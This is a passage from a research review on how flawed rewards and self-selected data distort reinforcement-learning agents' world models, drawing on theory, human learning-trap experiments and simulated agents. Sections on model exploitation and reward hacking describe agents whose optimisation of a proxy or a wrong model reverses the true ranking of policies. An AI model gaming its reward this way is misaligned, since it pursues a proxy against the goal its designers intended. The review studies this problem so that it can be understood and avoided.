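The ratio matters because a large error in a rare situation adds little to the average error. Suppose a model is exactly right about dry tiles but puts the slip rate on wet ones at 0.10 instead of 0.50. Ross and Bagnell's measure of error adds up the differences in the probabilities of all outcomes. On wet tiles, that is 0.4 for slipping plus 0.4 for not slipping, or 0.8. Averaged over data with 10% wet tiles, the error is only 0.08. For a policy that is on wet tiles 80% of the time, the average error is 0.64, eight times as much. If the data were split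 evenly between wet and dry tiles, the average error would be 0.40, and the mistake would be much harder to overlook.

The bound is an upper limit on the loss, and often a high one. With costs between 0 and 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, $H$ is 90. If both policies are on wet tiles 80% of the time and the average training error is 0.001, the robot's policy can have a total cost at most 0.72 higher than the other policy's with the 10% data, and 0.144 higher with the evenly split data. With a training error of 0.08, the limit for the 10% data is 57.6, which is no help because the total cost can never exceed 10. Ross and Bagnell construct cases in which the loss reaches the limit, but the bound is more useful for comparing datasets than for predicting losses.

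### Why more data fixes only one of the ratios

The two ratios in the bound respond differently to new data. The ratio for the agent's own policy, $c_{\hat{\pi}}$, can be very large when the agent learns from a single fixed batch. If the batch contains little data from some region, the model may make going there look better than it is, and the planner will then choose a policy that visits that region.

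Collecting data repeatedly removes this ratio from the bound. In Ross and Bagnell's procedure, the agent runs its current policy, combines the results with an equal amount of exploration data, refits the model and plans again. The current policy supplies half of each new batch, so no situation is more than twice as common under that policy as in the batch. A robot that underestimates the risk of slipping on wet tiles therefore soon records slips that can correct its model.

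The other ratio, $c_{\pi'}$, remains because the agent may never run the policy it is being compared with, so only the exploration data are certain to cover that policy. If those data come from the robot's usual routes, with 10% wet tiles, a policy that spends 80% of its time on wet tiles still has a ratio of 8 no matter how many rounds of data the robot collects. Ross and Bagnell regard this as inevitable because an agent cannot expect to match a policy that spends most of its time where the agent rarely explores.

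### After the reward is corrected

Ross and Bagnell assume that the agent knows the correct costs. When the reward is flawed, the most important comparison is with the best policy under the true reward, and the flaw may have kept the agent away from the states that policy would visit most.

This gap may not show while the flawed reward is in use. With the faulty sensor, wet tiles account for 10% of the robot's steps and 10% of its data, so its coverage ratio is 1. Then an engineer repairs the sensor, and the planner switches to a policy that spends 80% of its steps on wet tiles. The ratio rises to 8, although neither the data nor the model has changed. This suggests that the harm from a flawed reward may appear only after somebody corrects it, though the bound allows for such a loss without showing that it will occur.

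*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) provides some relevant evidence. Its tasks have two goals, one near the area where the agent later gathers new data and one far from it. At first, the near goal gives a reward of 4 and the far goal gives 2. The near goal's reward is then cut to 1, and the agent gathers new data only around that goal. An agent with a good model of the whole environment should now head for the far goal from almost everywhere.

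In a simple grid, an agent whose model predicted one step ahead adapted to a changed reward when its planner updated values across the whole grid. An agent whose model predicted two steps ahead failed to adapt, mostly moving back and forth without reaching either goal. What happens two steps ahead depends on the agent's next action, so the model's predictions, though learned from accurate observations, reflected the agent's habits under the old reward. After the reward changed, the predictions still reflected those habits wherever the agent had no new data.

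Two systems with neural-network world models, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also failed to adapt when they controlled a simulated robot arm, but the researchers traced these failures to errors in predicting rewards. The systems went on overestimating the reward at the near goal when they kept their old data, and forgot the rewards elsewhere when the researchers replaced it. These failures therefore do not show that the old reward had distorted the systems' models of movement. The grid experiment supports the inference more directly, though only for a model whose predictions depend on the agent's later actions.

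### When a model ranks policies in the wrong order

A planner needs a model that ranks policies correctly, which it can do even if its predictions are inaccurate. Suppose the robot can cross 10 wet tiles or take a detour over 14 dry ones. Each tile takes one second, and each slip adds two more. With the true slip rates, the wet route takes 20 seconds on average and the dry route 16.8. If the model estimates the wet slip rate at 0.10, it predicts 12 seconds for that route, so the robot picks the slower one. Any estimate above 0.34 would have led to the right choice.

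*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds its definition of model exploitation on such reversals. Let $J_T(\pi)$ now be the total reward that policy $\pi$ would earn if the environment behaved according to model $T$. The true model $T$ and a learned model $\hat{T}$ are exploitable, for a given reward and set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\hat{T}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{T}}(\pi)$$

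The definition adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which compares two reward functions instead of two models. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom never reverses the true ranking of two plans, although it can treat unequal plans as equal. A proxy that counts only the attic can reverse the ranking, because it places cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

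Such safe simplifications disappear once the robot can also choose at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, two rewards can avoid every reversal only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same for world models. The proof considers small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If some change raises the expected reward under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists, the two models must rank all policies the same way, unless one of them gives every policy the same expected reward.

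The result holds for any set that contains some policy and all slight variations of it, so restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help. If the agent instead chooses from a short list of fixed policies, then under a mild technical condition designers can always find a proxy reward that differs from the true one without reversing the ranking of any two policies, but no such guarantee exists for models. The paper's counterexample is less alarming than it sounds. Under every model, one of its three policies earns the maximum reward, one earns nothing and one falls in between, so no error in the model can change their ranking.

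The paper also shows that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, one can construct a flawed reward that reverses the same ranking in the true environment. This flawed reward gives the agent credit for going wherever the worse policy goes more often than the better one. The converse is false. Suppose the true reward is given only for pressing a red button, the flawed reward is given only for pressing a blue one, and both buttons always work. The flawed reward reverses the ranking of "always red" and "always blue", but no mistake about what happens after a press could do so. The relation between the two kinds of reversal is mathematical and does not mean that a wrong model causes a flawed reward, or vice versa.

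### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Tiny reversals may not matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also asks when a model can avoid large ones. It considers reversals in which the two models disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ in each direction. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, none can occur as long as the planner's effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is no longer than

$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

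The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards carry much weight. The model's error $\delta$ is the largest difference between the true and predicted probabilities of any set of outcomes, across all situations. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a model with $\delta = 0.01$ has a safe horizon of 11 steps. The robot's model with a slip rate on wet tiles of 0.10 instead of 0.50 has $\delta = 0.4$ and a safe horizon of only 2.6 steps, even if it is perfect on dry tiles.

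Skewed data make this condition harder to check, because the safe horizon depends on the worst error anywhere, which may be in a place the agent has never visited. An agent that plans beyond the safe horizon may still choose well. The formula allows for the worst environment and the worst pair of policies, and the agent may never have to choose between those two policies.

The theory also assumes a wrong model without explaining how it became wrong. It applies equally whether the model is wrong because it had little data or because a flawed reward kept the agent away from wet tiles, so it cannot show how much harm the flawed reward does. It covers only environments with a finite number of states and actions. Skalse and colleagues caution that even if a reversal is possible, training is far from guaranteed to find it. They were writing about rewards, but the same caution applies to models.

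### Wrong where the agent rarely goes

A more practical test is whether optimisation leaves the agent worse off than before. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes such a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which covers proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. A proxy of this kind is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

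*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives a small example of how a world model with low training loss can lead to bad decisions. From its starting region, an agent can take a familiar action that eventually leads to a reward of 1 at every step, or another action that leads to a region where every reward is negative. The agent has almost never taken the second action, so the model can be completely wrong about the bad region while barely increasing its training loss. In the example, it predicts a reward of 20 there. A planner that relies on the model will always choose the second action, and the agent will do worse than if it had never planned.

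The agent in this example predicts the wrong reward for a place, but the error draws the agent there, so further learning would soon expose the error.

In a second example from Delgrange and colleagues, a model merges two states because the agent's current policy does equally well in both. Suppose the agent reaches the first state 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. It nearly always takes a safe action, so the difference between the states hardly affects its results. Occasionally it tries a risky action in the first state and gets a reward of 2. In the second state, the same action would give a reward of -20, but the agent has almost never tried it there. If the agent switches to the risky action, it must do so in both states, because its model does not distinguish them. Its average reward is then $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 20 = -0.2$, which is worse than before. Merging the states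 was a reasonable simplification for the old policy, and the data from that policy contained almost no evidence against it.

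## Bad first impressions that are never rechecked: theory and experiments with people

An agent with an adequate model can still misjudge an option if its first few tries happen to go badly. A delivery robot that slips on its first two wet tiles may avoid wet tiles from then on and never discover that it was unlucky. This is the hot stove effect, which Denrell and March described in 2001. Psychologists have since tested it by letting people choose what to sample and then asking them what they believe. These experiments mainly concern how changed data lead to a wrong model and why the error lasts. Their rewards were accurate, so the effect of a flawed reward has to be inferred.

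### One more sample or ten

Denrell shows that when a learner thinks badly of an option, trying it less often is enough to bias the learner's estimate of it. Earlier theorists assumed that the learner stops trying it altogether.

In the main example, an option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples. If their average is positive, it takes ten more, and otherwise it takes one more. Its final estimate is the unweighted average of all its samples. Although the true mean is 0, the expected estimate is -0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative estimate.

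To see why, suppose the first two samples average +1, so they add up to 2. The learner then takes ten more, which add nothing on average, so the expected final estimate is $2/12$, or about 0.17. If the first two samples average -1, the learner takes only one more, so the expected estimate is $-2/3$, or about -0.67. Later data therefore dilute a lucky start much more than an unlucky one.

More generally, suppose the learner takes $k$ samples, then $h$ more if their average is above a threshold $c$ and $l$ more if it is not. For a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, Denrell derives

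$$\mathbb{E}[\text{estimate}] = -\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{2\pi}}\left(\frac{1}{k+l}-\frac{1}{k+h}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{k\,c^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

In the example, the first average is typically 0.564 above or below zero. Later samples shrink the positive averages to 0.094 and the negative ones to -0.376, so the bias is their midpoint, -0.141. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias is five times as large. A learner that took more samples after a bad start would be too optimistic instead.

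Denrell proves that the bias is negative for any distribution of payoffs, as long as a better start always leads to a larger second sample. The bias also affects learners that give recent outcomes more weight. It fades as samples accumulate, so it matters most when data are scarce or the learner has stopped sampling.

Learners that use Bayes' rule give a small sample less weight, but they can still be more likely to end up with a negative belief than a positive one. Denrell considers learners who know that the true means of different options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and proves that their final beliefs average exactly 0. Even so, 53.4% of them end up with a negative belief when the payoffs have a variance of 1, and 57.7% do when the variance is 5, although only half the options have a negative mean. Learners with a poor start stop sampling early, so their beliefs are negative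 but seldom extreme. A smaller group has positive beliefs that are more extreme, which brings the average back to 0.

### What a flawed reward would add

Denrell's learner receives an accurate reward, but we can infer the effect of a flawed one from the same set-up. Suppose the learner records every outcome correctly, but a fault subtracts 1 from its reward for this option. It will take ten more samples only if the first two outcomes average more than 1, so $c = 1$. If the fault adds 1 instead, $c = -1$. The table shows the results for a standard deviation of 1.

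| Fault in the reward | Learners who take only one more sample | Average error | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 | 8% | -0.05 | 0.38 |
| None | 50% | -0.14 | 0.46 |
| Subtracts 1 | 92% | -0.05 | 0.52 |

Marking the option down makes individual estimates less accurate but brings their average closer to the truth. Nearly every learner now takes the small sample, whatever its first results were, so luck has less influence on how much data it gathers. A flawed reward therefore leaves an agent with beliefs about the things it neglects that are based on very few observations and may be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

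The agent does become pessimistic if the faulty readings enter the estimate itself. Suppose a sensor reads 1 too low for the first two samples, and an engineer then repairs it. If the agent always took ten more samples, its final estimate would be 0.17 too low on average. But the low readings make the agent sample less, so it collects too few accurate readings to outweigh the faulty ones, and its estimate ends up 0.68 too low.

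### The bean game

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, measured people's beliefs with a computer game about beans. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles. Eating a bean either added or subtracted 10 points, and players learned a bean's effect only by eating it. After three rounds with the same 36 beans, the players sorted beans into good and bad without feedback.

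In the first experiment, 88 students classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones. The hot stove effect would explain the gap, because the students tended to avoid good beans they had wrongly judged to be bad.

Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment with 208 students to test whether greater attention to losses could explain the error. They showed some of the students what each refused bean would have done. The difference between good and bad beans disappeared in this group but remained large among players who saw only the effects of beans they accepted. This is strong evidence that the missing data caused the error, because the beans and their values were the same for both groups.

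In another experiment, with 137 students, the researchers changed the rewards. For one group, good beans gained 10 points and bad ones lost 2. For the other, good beans gained 2 and bad ones lost 10. The second group accepted fewer beans (63% against 73%) and was worse at recognising good beans relative to bad ones. The size of the rewards thus affected which beans people came to believe were good.

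That experiment comes close to showing how a reward can distort a model by changing the data people gather. But neither set of payoffs was flawed, and players who feared a large loss may have been more willing to call a bean bad when unsure. A further experiment, with 130 students, partly answers this second objection. Fazio and colleagues used the game's instructions and a series of mazes to encourage some players to seek gains and others to avoid losses. The cautious players accepted fewer beans and misjudged good ones more often relative to bad ones. This difference in misjudgments disappeared once the researchers accounted for how many beans each player had accepted.

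Even with full feedback, players remained pessimistic in one way, tending to judge beans they had never seen before as bad. Gaps in the data cannot explain this tendency, so there is no reason to expect it in an artificial agent.

### Learning traps

In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that persists despite extensive experience. They studied a trap that arises when people pay attention to too few features.

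In a typical version of the task, people decide whether to collect honey from cartoon bees. For example, bees with both spots and antennae might be dangerous and all others friendly. Collecting from a friendly bee earns a point, collecting from a dangerous one loses several, and avoiding a bee reveals nothing about it. Many people settle on a one-feature rule, such as avoiding every bee with spots. People who follow this rule never lose points, so they have no reason to suspect that spotted bees without antennae are friendly. Their belief is wrong only about bees they avoid, which makes this a self-confirming equilibrium.

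*How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) reports that about 20% of Rich and Gureckis's participants found the best rule and about 45% used a single feature. With four equally common kinds of bee, three of them friendly, the single-feature rule misses a third of the available points. FORRT's *The limits of learning*, an entry in a register of replications, records a successful repeat of the first experiment, with an effect of 0.46 standard deviations compared with 0.60 in the original.

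The trap is hard to escape alone. In two experiments by Budiono and colleagues, none of the 38 trapped people who kept learning alone found the best rule in another 64 trials. *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025) lists several remedies that Rich and Gureckis tried without success, including giving individual bees unique features, making outcomes less predictable and hiding some features. Some of these made learning worse overall.

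Hayes and colleagues also cite findings that people in a trap often miss important changes in the rewards. If artificial agents behave similarly, correcting a flawed reward may have little effect at first, because an agent will not notice a changed reward for an option it avoids.

Children seem less prone to such traps. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) found that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a similar task and learned its true structure better. The extra exploration can also hurt them, since a child who tries more options encounters more of the bad ones.

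### When a false impression fades

A false first impression does not always last. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, had people draw balls from two bags with identical contents, three quarters of one colour and a quarter of another. They first saw 12 draws from one bag and 4 from the other, in the correct proportions. They tended to conclude that the bag they had seen more often was more likely to yield the common colour.

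The participants then made 84 draws of their own. One colour won 10 points in the first experiment, with 300 people, and lost 10 points in the second, with 301 people. The other colour had no effect in either experiment. For some participants the better outcome came up in 75% of draws, and for the rest in 25%. The table shows how much more likely they thought the common colour was in the bag they had seen more often at first. The correct difference is zero.

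| Outcomes | How often the better outcome came up | Before free choice | After free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win or nothing | 75% | 10 points | 4 points |
| Win or nothing | 25% | 13 points | 2 points |
| Nothing or loss | 75% | 9 points | 7 points |
| Nothing or loss | 25% | 14 points | 1 point |

(The last two columns are in percentage points.)

Only the 7-point difference remained statistically distinguishable from zero. The false belief therefore faded in the experiment with gains, contrary to the researchers' prediction, but lasted in the rare-loss condition of the experiment with losses. Participants' choices showed a similar but less clear pattern.

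Harris and colleagues had found a lasting bias in 2020, in a version where people could win or lose points and won often. Vanlooy and colleagues suggest that the difference between a small win and nothing may have been too weak to keep people choosing the bag they preferred. Alternatively, people may be more likely to credit their own choice when they avoid a loss. The researchers ran the two experiments separately, so comparisons between gains and losses are tentative.

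The first impression in this study probably has no counterpart in a simple program, because one that counted the balls from each bag separately would have estimated 75% for both. The more relevant finding is that frequent good outcomes can make people explore less. A flawed reward that is given often for a familiar activity, such as the robot's bonus for dry tiles, might have the same effect. But the bias faded in the experiment with gains, so frequent rewards alone may not preserve a false belief.

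### How far the results apply to artificial agents

The bean game shows that a learner can form false beliefs because it sees only the results of its own choices. Many artificial agents learn under the same restriction, and Denrell's proof doesn't depend on any specifically human trait. The human evidence is unusually direct because researchers can ask people what they believe, whereas an artificial agent may score well on a task despite holding a false belief.

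The sizes of these effects are much less informative, because the participants made about 80 to 200 choices, while a simulated robot may take millions of steps. If the robot still crosses wet tiles occasionally and keeps a separate estimate of how often it slips on them, early bad luck will eventually stop mattering. Human results may be a better guide to agents that learn from a handful of attempts, such as a language model that writes down its conclusions.

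People also explore differently from many artificial agents. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* (2026) reports that people usually sampled the options they were less sure of, but avoided them when overall uncertainty was especially high. A simple exploration bonus for uncertainty would not make an agent avoid those options. Designers could also change the size of the bonus, so the share of people who fall into a trap does not predict how many agents would.

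### Learning from other people's choices

*Learning what they think vs. learning what they do* (Park and Puranam, 2020) identifies two ways to correct a false belief that keeps the learner from gathering evidence against it. The learner can act against the belief, or it can receive evidence that does not come from its own actions. Other learners can supply such evidence, even if they know no more about the task overall.

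Hayes and colleagues tested this with the bee task in two experiments, with 174 and 150 participants. After an initial period of learning, participants watched 32 decisions by a simulated player. They saw which bees the player approached but not what happened next. Nearly 40% of trapped participants who watched a player use the best rule later discovered it. In the second experiment, trapped participants watched a player use the other single-feature rule, which was just as limited as their own. About 30% of them still found the best rule, apparently because the player approached some bees they had been avoiding. People who already knew the best rule almost always kept it after watching a player use a worse one.

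These percentages come from small groups. Only 56 people in the first experiment and 50 in the second were in a trap, and some of them watched a player who shared their rule. Budiono and colleagues found weaker effects when participants saw a partner's decision after each of their own. In their first experiment, with 176 people, only seven trapped participants had a partner who used the best rule, and one of the seven escaped. They then used programmed partners in a study with 184 people. About a third of trapped participants escaped after seeing the best rule in use, but fewer than 10% did after seeing the other single-feature rule.

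Part of the difficulty was working out what rule the partner was using. In a third experiment, 192 participants also read a description of that rule. The share who found the best rule rose to 80% with a partner who used the best rule, and to over 30% with a partner who used the other single-feature rule. But more than 15% of the participants with the second kind of partner copied the partner's rule, moving from one trap to another.

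Park and Puranam simulated two reinforcement learners choosing among 50 options and compared different ways of sharing information. Learners that saw each other's actions and results did better than learners working alone. Learners that averaged their beliefs improved quickly at first but eventually did worse than those working alone, because they came to agree on what to choose and stopped producing evidence about other options. Learners that shared in both ways performed much like those that only averaged their beliefs.

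In another simulation, every learner saw the results of all the options in each round, and the advantage of learning from others disappeared within a few rounds. Most of the benefit had therefore come from evidence about options the learner had not chosen, and little from a larger sample. Averaging beliefs worked better when there were many options, small differences between them, or little time. Otherwise, a group of robots might do better to share their logs than to merge their models.

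Sharing observations helps only if the others behave differently. In the first experiment by Hayes and colleagues, 93% of trapped participants who watched someone else follow the same rule they were using kept using it. Robots with the same faulty sensor would all favour dry tiles, so even a large shared log might contain little evidence about wet ones.

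## Experiments with simulated reinforcement learning agents

Researchers who build a simulation know exactly how it works, so they can measure how much an agent's model differs from the simulation. They can also change the agent's reward and keep everything else the same. Very few have done both in one experiment. Most of the agents described here pursued accurate rewards, so the results mainly concern how changes in the data lead to a wrong model.

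### Bacteria that learn by swimming

*Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) comes closest to a direct test. It simulates bacteria that search for the source of a chemical. At each step, a bacterium senses only whether it is facing towards the source (a positive gradient) or away from it (a negative one). It then either runs, which moves it one unit forward, or tumbles, which turns it in a random direction. To reach the source, it should run in positive gradients and tumble in negative ones.

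A bacterium starts with a random model of what its actions do. For each of the four combinations of action and gradient, the model gives the probability that the next gradient will be positive.

The study is based on active inference, a theory in which an agent's goals take the form of observations it expects to make. These bacteria expect positive gradients, and that preference does the job of a reward. A bacterium that pursues both its goal and information gives each action $u$ the score

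$$\text{score}(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln P(o)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln Q(\theta \mid s,o,u) - \ln Q(\theta)\right]$$

The first term is high when the action is likely to produce a preferred observation $o$. The second is how much the bacterium expects to learn about its model's parameters $\theta$. Tschantz and colleagues compared this combined strategy with three others, in which bacteria used only the goal term, used only the information term, or acted at random. They trained 300 models with each strategy and measured how far each was from a "true" model, which had the same structure but unlimited data on every combination of action and gradient.

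| Actions chosen for | Accuracy across all situations | Accuracy for the agent's own actions | Models that never learned to approach the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | Lowest | Highest | 36% |
| Goal and information | Third | Second | None |
| Information only | Joint highest | Lowest | None |
| Nothing (random) | Joint highest | Third | None |

The models differed in overall accuracy because the bacteria had different experiences. Over 1,000 steps, the bacteria that acted at random or to gain information sampled the possible transitions fairly evenly. Those with a goal spent much more time running up the gradient, so they learned substantially less about the other three parts of the model. The goal-only bacteria learned as much as the random ones about running up the gradient, and those with the combined strategy learned more.

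Tschantz and colleagues also distinguished active accuracy, which is how well a model predicts the results of actions the bacterium chooses, from passive accuracy, which is how well it predicts the results of random actions. The goal-only models were the least accurate overall but had the best active accuracy, so testing each model only on its own agent's behaviour would have ranked them first.

### The same environment with the opposite goal

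In the most informative run, Tschantz and colleagues reversed the bacteria's preference, so that they sought negative gradients, and kept the environment and the learning rule the same. The bacteria with a goal then mostly ran down the gradient and learned more about doing so. Reversing the preference did not change the models of bacteria that acted at random or to gain information. This indicates that the preference affected the models through the bacteria's behaviour and had no direct effect on what they learned from a given observation.

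A designer who wanted the bacteria to find the source but gave the reward the wrong sign would produce this same reversed run. In that sense, the experiment covers both the link from reward to behaviour and the link from data to model. It does not cover the link to bad decisions, because the researchers did not restore the bacteria's original goal and test how well they pursued it. The model also keeps its four parts separate, like the delivery robot's model with its two slip rates, so enough visits would correct each part.

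Agents with different goals can learn similar world models. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes a way to recover the world model implicit in an agent that has learned only how valuable its actions are. In MountainCar, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, agents trained to reach particular velocities contained almost the same model as agents trained on the original set-up's goals. In Reacher, where the agent moves a simulated arm, the recovered models were accurate even about variables that the reward never directly depended on.

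A likely reason, which the experiment does not establish, is that a car cannot reach many different velocities without passing through many positions. That would fit the theory, because the different goals would then produce similar data, whereas the bacteria's two goals sent them in opposite directions.

### Bad bootstraps

Goal-directed learning also produced a lasting failure that Tschantz and colleagues call a bad bootstrap. A poor early model leads to poor actions, which gather poor data, which keep the model poor. After 4,000 steps of learning, 36% of the goal-only models could not bring a bacterium even 50 units closer to the source in 1,000 further steps. Extending learning to 10,000 steps did not help.

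The researchers examined one failed model, picked at random. It made the bacterium tumble all the time, even when it was facing the source. The model predicted that, in a positive gradient, running was less likely than tumbling to lead to another positive gradient. The bacterium therefore never ran there and never gathered the data that would have shown the model was wrong.

This can easily happen. Running towards the source keeps the gradient positive with a probability close to 1. A tumble leaves the bacterium facing the source about half the time, so after many tumbles its estimate for tumbling will settle near 0.5. If its initial estimate for running is 0.4, it will keep tumbling and the estimate will stay at 0.4. If the initial estimate is 0.6, it will eventually run and discover the true probability.

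Errors in the other direction correct themselves. A bacterium that wrongly expects running to help in a negative gradient will run and soon observe that the gradient stays negative. The hot stove effect has the same asymmetry, and the trapped bacterium is in a self-confirming equilibrium.

Tschantz and colleagues then gave the combined strategy to a bacterium with one of these failed models. It tumbled for about 900 steps, during which it had less and less left to learn from tumbling, while the expected information from running stayed the same. Eventually running had the higher score. The bacterium ran, learned that running towards the source keeps the gradient positive, and from then on ran in positive gradients.

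*Memento 3* (2026) describes the same problem in an agent that repeatedly revises its own world model. It warns that a plausible but wrong model can survive if the agent's actions never expose the model's errors. Rewording the same hypothesis does not help, so the agent keeps several competing models and picks at random among those that still fit its observations and lead to different behaviour.

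### Less accurate models that worked better

In a separate test, Tschantz and colleagues placed each bacterium 400 units from the source and gave it 1,000 steps without further learning. Every bacterium used the combined strategy, so any difference in performance came from the models. Models learned with the combined strategy consistently brought bacteria close to the source, and did so after less training than models learned at random or for information, even though they were less accurate overall. The researchers could also delete more parameters from these models without making them worse by a standard statistical measure. They do not conclude that agents should aim for the most accurate model possible.

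This agrees with the theory of value equivalence, in which a model needs to be right only about what affects the agent's rewards. Tschantz and colleagues go further and argue that some inaccuracies help the agent act well. This argument rests largely on active inference, which treats a goal as a kind of false belief that the agent makes true by acting. The simulations support the more modest claim that bacteria with the combined strategy used limited data to learn the parts of the model they needed.

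Which parts of the model the agents needed depended on their goal. The parameters that could most often be deleted described running in a negative gradient and tumbling in a positive one. A bacterium whose goal was to move away from the source would need those parameters. A model that keeps only what a flawed reward requires could therefore be a poor starting point once designers correct the reward.

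Data can be too narrow even when the goal is fixed. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) studied a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. When they gave more weight to data near the best known sequence of movements, the program learned the task from fewer examples. But it did worse when all its training data was very close to that sequence, because the model could not handle small deviations.

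### Models that fit the agent's own habits

A large neural network might generalise better from narrow data than the bacteria's four-part model. But the study of MuZero by He and colleagues suggests that a large network does not solve the problem, because MuZero's models were less accurate for action sequences that the agent was less likely to take.

The researchers tested every possible eight-action sequence in the pole-balancing task and every possible four-action sequence in the spacecraft and Breakout tasks. The pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' behaviour had become less varied.

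In a second test, He and colleagues saved copies of each agent at different points in training and used the model from each copy to evaluate the policies of all the others. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. This makes it less plausible that unusual actions simply have consequences that are harder to predict. If some policies were just harder to predict than others, models from every stage would have been most accurate for the same easy ones. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, where the researchers looked only five steps ahead instead of ten.

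Lambert and colleagues found something similar in models that, unlike MuZero's, predict the next state. They trained 50 pole-balancing models of each type on data from an agent's own attempts, then tested them on data spread evenly over all possible situations. As training continued, the error on the evenly spread data rose rapidly, although the models still improved slowly on data like their training data.

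These errors may also be biased in one direction. *Biased Dreams* (2026) examined the kind of world model used in Dreamer systems. The models consistently overestimated reward when they predicted ahead without new observations, but were accurate when an observation corrected them at each step. The predicted sequences tended to drift towards regions that were well represented in the training data, which in tasks with frequent rewards appeared to be the regions where the agent did well.

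If that explanation is right, an agent that seeks reward fills its data with rewarding situations, and its model underestimates how easily it could end up in worse ones. The rewards in these tasks were accurate, so the study did not test the effect of a flawed reward. In that case, the familiar regions would be those the flawed reward favours, and imagined events might drift towards them instead.

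### Learning from another agent's data

Self-chosen data also have an important advantage, though so far they have looked like a handicap. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) paired two agents with identical designs. The active agent played Atari games and learned from the results. The passive agent learned from the same data in the same order, but had no influence on what the active agent did. Otherwise, the two differed only in the random starting values of their networks.

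The design is based on a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but one controlled the movements of both. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

The passive agents generally did much worse, which Ostrovski and colleagues call the tandem effect. It appeared across a set of 57 Atari games and in several simpler tasks. After 100 million steps of training, the two agents ranked different actions highest in more than 75% of situations on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

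In a stricter version, the researchers trained one agent, copied it and stopped the original from learning. The copy kept learning from data the original produced, so at first it was learning from behaviour identical to its own. Its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues favour an explanation based on actions that are rare in the data. A neural network estimates their value from more familiar actions, and some of its estimates will be too high. An active agent tries the overrated action, gets a worse result than predicted and learns from it. A passive agent may choose the same action when the researchers test it, but the result never enters its training data.

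Several further experiments support this account:

- Passive agents did better when the active agent took more random actions, which put more of the rare actions into the data.
- More training on the same data made passive agents worse, so they had not simply trained too little.
- Passive agents improved substantially when 10% to 20% of their data came from their own play, and the gap disappeared at 50%.

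These agents learned the values of actions and had no world model. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated the comparison with DreamerV3, which has one, on 31 tasks that included simulated robots and simple games. Passive agents again tended to do worse, and their world models made larger errors on the paths they took during testing. In a maze, the typical place on the active agent's final path appeared 650 times in its training data. A passive agent trained on the same data in the same order, but the typical place on its own final path appeared 37 times in that data.

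Errors in the passive agents' world models caused only part of the gap between them and the active agent. When Chen and colleagues gave passive agents the active agent's world model, the gap nearly closed in a task with a one-legged hopping robot but remained large in one with a four-legged robot. The passive agents' policies also had problems of their own, separate from the world model's. The researchers also measured each model's error on the path its own agent took, so part of the difference in error arose because the agents had gone to different places.

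Chen and colleagues also compared different rewards for gathering data. An agent that pursued only the task kept to a few routes through the maze, whereas one with a bonus for visiting places where its models disagreed covered the maze much more evenly. Passive agents usually learned better from data gathered by an agent pursuing only this bonus. On two hard tasks, however, they performed much worse with such data than with task-driven data, because so much of it was irrelevant to the task.

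The tandem effect complicates the account of how a reward distorts a model, because an agent's choices narrow its data but also expose the errors that currently mislead it. A flawed reward changes which errors get corrected. The robot with the faulty sensor constantly acts on its model of dry tiles, so it soon discovers any mistake in that model, while its mistakes about wet tiles remain.

After an engineer repairs the sensor, the robot is rather like a passive agent, because a different policy produced its log. Unlike a passive agent, it can start to gather its own data. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 10% self-generated data was generally enough to restore performance. This is encouraging, but their agents received this data throughout training, and their reward did not change partway through.

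### Data from a broader policy

The tandem experiments compare agents that can choose their data with agents that cannot. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, tested more directly whether broader behaviour leads to a better world model. They used 680 human demonstrations to train a real robot arm to push a T-shaped block, then compared two versions of its policy from the same training run, one from after 46 passes through the training data and the final one from after 200. They measured breadth by how often the robot succeeded at least once in several attempts from the same starting position. The earlier version beat the final one by 20% on this measure with five attempts, and by 10% on single attempts.

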